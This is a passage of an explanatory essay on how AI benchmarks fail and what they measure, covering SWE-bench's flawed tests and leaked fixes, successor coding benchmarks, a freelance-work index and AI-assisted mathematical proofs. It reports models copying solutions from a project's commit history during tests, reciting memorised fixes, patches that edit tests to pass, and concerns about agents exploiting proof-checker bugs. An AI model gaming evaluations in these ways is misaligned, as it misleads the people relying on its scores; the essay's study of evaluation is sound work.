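This result is about the worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations on CIFAR-10 and SNLI. They gave more weight to the examples the latest model had missed, instead of asking people for new ones. They used only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets, and runs that started badly stayed bad. The models were small, and real annotators would write new sentences, so the simulations don't show where an actual dynamic benchmark would stall.

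Wrong labels make the problem worse because no model can learn to predict a random label. Examples with random labels therefore keep turning up among the mistakes and eventually make up a substantial share of the data. Guo found the same problem on ImageNet, where most of the images that every classifier missed had wrong labels.

Shirali and colleagues found a design that reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the mistakes of the earlier votes to the starting data, and then takes a vote of the three results. This requires nine rounds of people finding new mistakes, which become harder to find as the models improve.

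## SWE-bench: a coding benchmark from release to retirement

A model that only has to pick a label can pick the right one for a bad reason, as BERT did on GLUE's inference tasks. Code seems harder to fake, because anyone can run it to see whether it works. That made SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had produced the most widely used version, stopped reporting scores on it. Some of its tests rejected correct code, others accepted bad code, and models had seen many of the answers.

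### A bug report, the old code and hidden tests

Much of the world's open-source software is on GitHub, a website where anyone can read a project's code and its history. A user who finds a bug files a short written report, called an issue. A programmer then submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request. It often includes new tests, which are small programs that check whether the change works. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it if they approve.

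Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, a model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, on average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It has to write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The human programmer's patch, the reference fix, changes about 33 lines on average. The model's patch is checked with tests that the model never sees. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and show whether the patch broke something else. A task counts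 as solved only if every test passes.

### From 2 percent to 81

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. The score was low partly because Claude 2 could not browse the code. A keyword search chose files for it instead, and in almost half of the tasks the search found none of the files that needed changing. More than half of Claude 2's patches could not be applied to the code.

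Later systems were agents that could open files, run code and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers to a task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) reports a top score of 55 percent on this version in December 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9 percent in February 2026, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier.

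These figures don't form one continuous series, since Verified leaves out many unfair tasks. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands and shows it the results. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that scores in its own test runs improved significantly after a major upgrade of its scaffold and token limits in February 2026. But most of the rise since 2023 must come from better models. When Jimenez and colleagues showed Claude 2 only the lines around each correct fix, which no scaffold could improve on much, it solved just 5.9 percent of the tasks.

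### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent).

The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, a user asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program, to read type hints, which are notes stating what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests start by importing a function of that name, which the issue never mentions. A model that writes a correct fix but gives the function another name fails before the tests check what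 its code does.

In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the issue did not mention. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs. The task describes only one, but its tests cover all three.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent. The best score was less than 3 points below that, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

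Models could still raise their scores by passing tasks they should have failed. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 had information about the software after the fix. Its written reasoning includes a remark that Django, the web framework in question, may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

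### Fixes recited from memory

To see the extent of this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix and the tests for each task, and 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

All three models could reproduce a reference fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Given a phrase from an issue about Django's login code, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact condition that the fix had added. Gemini 3 Flash recited the corrected pattern for checking usernames, with the right line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. This is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix, because the fix deleted that comment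 and the code beneath it, and Opus could have learned both from any copy of Astropy that predates the fix.

OpenAI's probes show that answers had leaked, but not how much the leak raised scores, because OpenAI does not say how many tasks the models remembered. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for such an effect in 2023 by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87 percent of the older tasks and 4.23 percent of the newer ones. It solved so few that a large effect could hardly have appeared. Jimenez and colleagues also noted that anyone could keep adding issues more recent than a model's training data, but most developers went on reporting scores on the same 500 tasks.

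A newer experiment comes closer to measuring the effect in points. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. All four models they tested did worse on the disguised versions.

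| Model | Original code (%) | Disguised code (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with strong signs of leakage | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Renaming caused most of the decline in performance, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. Without familiar names, the models spent far more effort navigating the code. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

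Perhaps the disguise just makes the code confusing, as it would for a human programmer working in a database library where every "query" had become a "ledger". Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) with or without the disguise. But the same proportional drop as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so one lucky run could hide much of the effect.

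Even if the drop is entirely due to familiarity, some of that familiarity is useful, because programmers who use Django want a model that knows Django. Reports of how much models remember also partly reflect general familiarity. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76 percent of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53 percent for files outside it. Only the difference between these rates suggests special exposure to SWE-bench.

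Some developers now try to correct their own scores for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened several SWE-bench versions for signs of it before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left the tasks it flagged out of its headline scores.

### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

The cleanest way to measure a leak is to write a new test of the same difficulty, as Recht and colleagues tried to do for ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of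 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new test was no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models of the time, including the leading versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. On ImageNet, every model had dropped by a similar amount and the ranking held. Here the drop varied by model, so the old scores had overstated how well some models did compared with others.

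The strongest models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems without leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and its developer probably would not have cleaned the data for that model alone. Weaker models could still solve many new problems despite having seen leaked answers. Phi-2's score dropped 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

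Leaks also don't explain some of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of having seen it, tended to drop more, but the correlation was weak. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having seen the test, while the Llemma models had trained on a few of its problems and their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

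Nobody outside the company that built a model knows how often a question appeared in its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, controlled this by training small models from scratch on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores barely rose with up to 10 copies, but rose sharply at around 100. They fell back to almost nothing when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which showed that the models had learned no mathematics.

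A hundred copies made up roughly 2 percent of the training data for the largest of these models, a far larger share than a benchmark would occupy in a commercial model's training data. But that largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the experiment doesn't show how many copies a leading model needs. Long solutions were harder to reproduce from memory than short ones, and letting the model choose its words more randomly could wipe out the gain. But a SWE-bench fix is often only a few lines long, and the model needs to remember only the part it could not have worked out, such as the name of a function.

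### Practice that isn't cheating

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes "training on the test task" from cheating by training a language model on the test questions themselves. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a benchmark tests when preparing a model, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to its training data. The paper treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

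They compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larger models trained on more text normally score higher, so the researchers fitted a formula that takes the amount of computation into account:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in its pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

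The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained more because they had not been trained on this kind of material before. Musgrave and colleagues had used much the same remedy in metric learning.

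Leaked answers could also have produced the original lead, so the researchers tried a different comparison. HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which a model's choice is normally the ending it rates most likely. Newer models had no lead in this format. When the researchers listed the same endings as options A to D and asked for a letter, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple-choice questions.

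Developers can prepare for SWE-bench in the same legitimate way. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 practice tasks from 37 other projects. A model that trains on them gets better at fixing reported bugs in Python projects, which many users want. But its score may rise faster than its ability to design a new program or to write code that other people can work with. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test coding agents, so we can't tell from their results how much of the climb to 80.9 percent came from practice.

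### Patches that pass and patches that people accept

The hidden tests can also be too lenient. Programmers write tests to confirm their own fix, so a different, incorrect fix may also pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches that passed every test the developers had written. More than a third of the definitely incorrect patches were wrong because they included extra changes that the human programmer had not made.

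*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated stricter tests for half of the tasks in Verified. These tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth. A year earlier, the added tests and corrected grading in *UTBoost* had lowered the leader's score only from 55 to 53.6 percent. Some of the new rejections in *SWE-ABS* may be unfair, since automatically written tests can also demand more than the issue asks for, but the drop of more than 16 points is large enough that it would still be substantial even if many of them were.

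In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 tasks from Verified. The agents ran on five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). METR asked the maintainers to judge each patch as they would in their normal work, without telling them whether a person or a machine had written it.

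The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and some of the issues were old, so even a good patch had a substantial chance of rejection. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68 percent. For example, if maintainers would accept an agent's patches on 34 percent of all tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent.

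After this adjustment, the agents' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Even allowing for noise in the reviews, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the bug.

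METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55 and 81 percent, which would put the adjusted score of the agent with 34 percent between 42 and 62.

METR cautions that the gap does not prove the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style. The study does show that an agent scoring 60 percent on SWE-bench would settle far fewer than 60 percent of a project's issues unaided.

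The gap may also have been growing. Scores from the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the gap appeared to be closing. This evidence is too weak to show that agents were increasingly learning to pass the tests rather than to write code maintainers would accept.

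METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good patches. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue (3.7 percent). OpenAI found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4 percent of the tasks it examined.

Most of this difference comes from the samples. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are more common among those. As a share of the whole benchmark, its figure is 16.4 percent. METR's 27 issues came from three projects, and some of the agents were much weaker than o3, so they often failed for reasons other than unfair tests. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent. The reviewers also answered different questions, since a test that would reject some correct patch is unfair even if the patch an agent submitted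 was wrong.

### Five months with the successor

When OpenAI gave up Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes as a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had tested whether models had memorized the tasks, and it found fewer and milder leaks than in Verified, with no model able to recite a complete fix.

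OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that the best score on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, a climb that began before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by running the code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The first method found 200 broken tasks, 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

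The flaws were mostly familiar: tests that check for unstated details, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Only the weak tests make a task easier. Roughly a quarter of the tasks had other flaws that made them unfair to a model that did exactly what the description asked. Such a model should have scored at most about 75 to 77 percent, yet the best score was 80.3 percent.

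Models can exceed that limit by guessing a project's naming habits, which is a real skill, by remembering the answer, or by looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the project's commit history, the stored record of every change to its code. No check of their training data would have caught this, because the models found the answers during the test. Epoch AI prevents such copying on Verified by deleting all history later than the issue and cutting off internet access.

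Pro was meant to improve on Verified, but its tasks came from project histories in the same way. People write pull requests for colleagues who can ask questions, and the discussion often settles details that never reach the issue or the tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail that lists the hidden requirements in the tests and the results of leakage checks, and gives each model a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

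### Tests written from scratch

Newer benchmarks try to avoid these problems by using new tasks written by paid programmers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has 100 such tasks, each an unpublished change to a real project, and 76 of them are kept secret. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of about 33 in the original SWE-bench. Graders give partial credit, but a patch that lacks an essential property can't earn full marks. Before a task enters the benchmark, its grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to the untouched code. For 30 tasks, the researchers also wrote patches that cheat, for example by editing the tests, and made sure the grader rejects them.

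In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 32 and 34. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, the same four models scored within 0.9 points of each other. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain why the models scored so much closer together on DeepSWE, because both benchmarks keep published fixes out. DeepSWE gives no partial credit and its tasks were probably too easy to separate these models, whereas Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found hard. That selection makes the absolute scores on their benchmark hard to interpret, for the reason Bowman gave about adversarial tests.

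Scores also spread out under the stricter standard of Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has open-source maintainers write the criteria for what they would merge, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Six models that scored between 47 and 55 percent on the previous version scored between 24 and 46 percent on this one, with Claude Opus 5.5 again in first place. Someone comparing those models on the older version would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

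## Capability outside the leaderboards: paid work and unsolved mathematics

AI systems could get a high score on every benchmark discussed so far without the intended ability, through shortcuts such as a leaked fix, a telltale word or a lucky draw. But by late 2026 they could also do some work that nobody had turned into a leaderboard. One model could complete about two in five of a set of real freelance jobs, and AI systems had helped prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This suggests that shortcuts don't explain most of the progress on benchmarks.

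### What a reasonable client would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected work that somebody had already paid for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the job site Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each includes the brief, the files needed for the job and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

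An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. SWE-bench's hidden tests have a similar weakness, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed them.

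In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Many failures were crude. Agents delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Almost 18 percent of deliverables had corrupted files. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for the model of that name and 17.9 to 21.3 percent for three other models.

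Chance can't explain a rise of that size, because the margin of error on a couple of hundred projects is about 6 points. Leaked answers probably don't explain it either, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private and nobody can find the briefs by searching the web. Some of Fable's lead over the other three models may come from extra computation, since Anthropic ran it at high effort.

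The 41.3 percent is a share of projects, not of their dollar value. In 2025 Manus succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent of the value. If agents still do better on the cheaper jobs, they can do less than 41 percent of the work by value. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

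The human judges matter more now than they did in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but nearly every project failed then, and two judges who each passed a random 2.5 percent of the projects would have agreed 95 percent of the time. Now that two in five projects pass, the judges face many more close calls, and they have at most 20 minutes to review work that took a professional a day or more. In that time, a judge can see that a video is too short but may miss a flaw in a floor plan that a builder would find later.

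Developers also now have a reason to raise their scores on the index, because Anthropic lists it among its launch results. At $41 a project, a company could buy 10,000 similar jobs as training material for about $410,000. This would be training on the test task rather than cheating, and users would probably get a more useful model. But the score would rise faster than the model's ability at other kinds of remote work. Nobody could have tuned a model to the index before the 2.5 percent result, but developers could have done so before later results.

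### A proof that nobody could have leaked

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, so the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below any number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note and a library of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

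An open problem like the Riemann hypothesis avoids most of the flaws of ordinary benchmarks. Answers to exam questions are written in advance and can end up in training data, but there was no proof of the hypothesis to copy. The task was also stated exactly, because the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted the wording. SWE-bench's tests, by contrast, sometimes required a function name that wasn't in the bug report.

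Luck also distorts results less in unsolved mathematics than on leaderboards, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. On Chatbot Arena, the highest score among 27 identical models overstates their ability, since it is highest only by chance.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

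They had reason to be this thorough, because a proof checker is a grader and can have loopholes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a burst of bugs found that year in Lean's core and in other checkers, many of them by AI models. Some Lean users worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. No benchmark of freelance work or software patches has a grader nearly that reliable.

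The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that when a staff member asked Claude to attempt the problem in August, it failed but improved a known result about how many of the zeros must lie on the critical line. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search in the successful attempt from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude may have failed in August because that version lacked the ability or because it didn't have Alpöge's guidance.

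### Two proofs on one day

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem concerns two formulas that differ only in their signs. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, too many to add up one by one when n is large. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that clears the table column by column. Nobody had found a shortcut for the permanent, and in the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists using only additions and multiplications.

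Anthropic's proof shows that any such calculation needs at least about 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k·log n), and for every k, c·(log n)^(4/3) exceeds k·log n once n is large enough, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses, so how many operations the permanent requires is still unknown.

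Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Both end with diagonalization, an old method of building something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed largely to separate the permanent from the determinant, so the models were not just completing the approach specialists favoured. Because systems from two companies succeeded, a single lucky run is a poor explanation.

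The best-known related open question is P versus NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the new technique works only for calculations built from addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than ordinary computation. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. Aaronson doesn't rule out AI settling it as early as next week.

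Selection still matters for anyone who wants to know how often AI succeeds. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, and Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that these were under 10 percent of the problems the AI had tried. The successes are enough to show that models can go beyond their training data, but a mathematician deciding whether to give a problem to an AI also needs to know about the rest of the attempts.

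### Work without a checker

A reliable proof checker makes mathematics a clean test for models, but also easy for them to practise. A model can attempt a proof and, if the computer rejects it, try again as often as its developer will pay for. Most work has no such checker. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents failed because they couldn't check their own output, especially in architecture, games and other jobs where someone has to look at the result or try it out.

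By November 2026 Anthropic's models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet the company's Fable model failed nearly six in ten freelance projects, most of which a professional could finish within a few days. The comparison is a little unfair, since the proof was one success with an expert's guidance, while the freelance index averages results from jobs the models did alone. Still, it's a good reason not to assume that a system that can do very hard mathematics can do everything people find easier. But the index rose by almost 39 points in 13 months without an automatic checker, so progress has not been limited to work that can be checked automatically.

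In some fields, experts can take the checker's place. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Aaronson says this had been a huge open problem for decades. The three say the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that they then verified and simplified the argument. This works when experts can recognise a correct answer, which is much easier for an algorithm than for a ten-year business plan.

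### Putting 41 benchmarks on one scale

Freelance jobs and theorems are two samples of what AI can do. Researchers can also look for real ability by checking whether scores on very different tests rise together, since a model that had only fitted one test would improve only on that test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would favour models that had taken only easy tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

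expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

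*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier version of this scale with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The combined scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average. Combining tests seems to cancel some of their individual faults.

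Epoch AI's index can't cancel out every flaw in the scores it uses. Epoch's *Included benchmarks* reports that the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had errors in at least 40 percent of its problems, so Epoch has to rescale those scores. The index also takes each model's best result across settings, which slightly favours models that people have tested in more ways.

### What a common factor proves

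Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The figure is 0.79 within a category such as coding and 0.68 between categories. These correlations make adaptive overfitting an unlikely explanation for most of the gains, because fitting the quirks of one set of coding problems wouldn't help with mathematics.

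But some of the correlation arises because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will agree more for this reason alone, and that models released within a few months of each other may rank quite differently from test to test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the common factor, which accounts for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same either way.

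A deep ability would carry over to work that no developer had prepared for, while a collection of separately trained skills might not. Epoch sees a little evidence for the second possibility, the contingent world, in a second, weaker pattern. Around the end of 2025, Claude models did better than their overall level predicted on tasks that involve operating a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which fitted Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The weakness in mathematics did not last, since within a year Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This could be because general ability had risen far enough to include research mathematics, or because Anthropic had worked on mathematics, so it fits either world.

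Scores on different benchmarks can also rise together because developers train their models for many benchmarks. Much of newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K came from training on similar questions. The freelance projects and the open problems are therefore better evidence of capability than another correlation, because in both cases models showed abilities that earlier leaderboards had not directly rewarded.

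### Better methods or more computers

Even if the ability is real, benchmark competition may not have caused it, since developers have also spent enormous sums on computing power and data. To separate the effects of competition and spending, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They attributed more of the total improvement to growth in computation than to this gain in efficiency. In 2025 Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate with the combined benchmark scale and got a faster rate, though it was broadly consistent with the earlier one.

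If the computation needed for a given result halves every 8 months, each unit of computation becomes about 2.8 times as useful every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. If efficiency and computation multiply, their shares of the progress are proportional to the logarithms of these growth rates. Better methods then account for 43 percent at Anthropic's rate of spending and 49 percent at OpenAI's. The range of 5 to 14 months gives a share between 30 and 60 percent. These shares are rough, because companies spend much of that money on serving customers, chips improve each year, and the data behind the 8-month figure end in 2023.

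The calculation also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing individual innovations from small models. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others described in the literature for less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, whose advantage grows with computation. This most valuable method paid off mainly because companies bought more computers, so there is no fixed split between gains from methods and gains from computers.

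This agrees with Narang and colleagues, who rebuilt dozens of Transformer modifications and found that most made no difference. But benchmark competition did help select the Transformer itself, which its inventors introduced with record scores on standard translation tests. The loop seems to have produced a few very large improvements and many small or imaginary ones.

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count any improvement that computation doesn't explain as "algorithmic", including gains from better training data and from practice for the test. An efficiency estimate based on GSM8K scores, for example, would have counted the newer models' extra practice as better methods. Estimates that rely on benchmarks are therefore probably somewhat too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

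### Programmers' output

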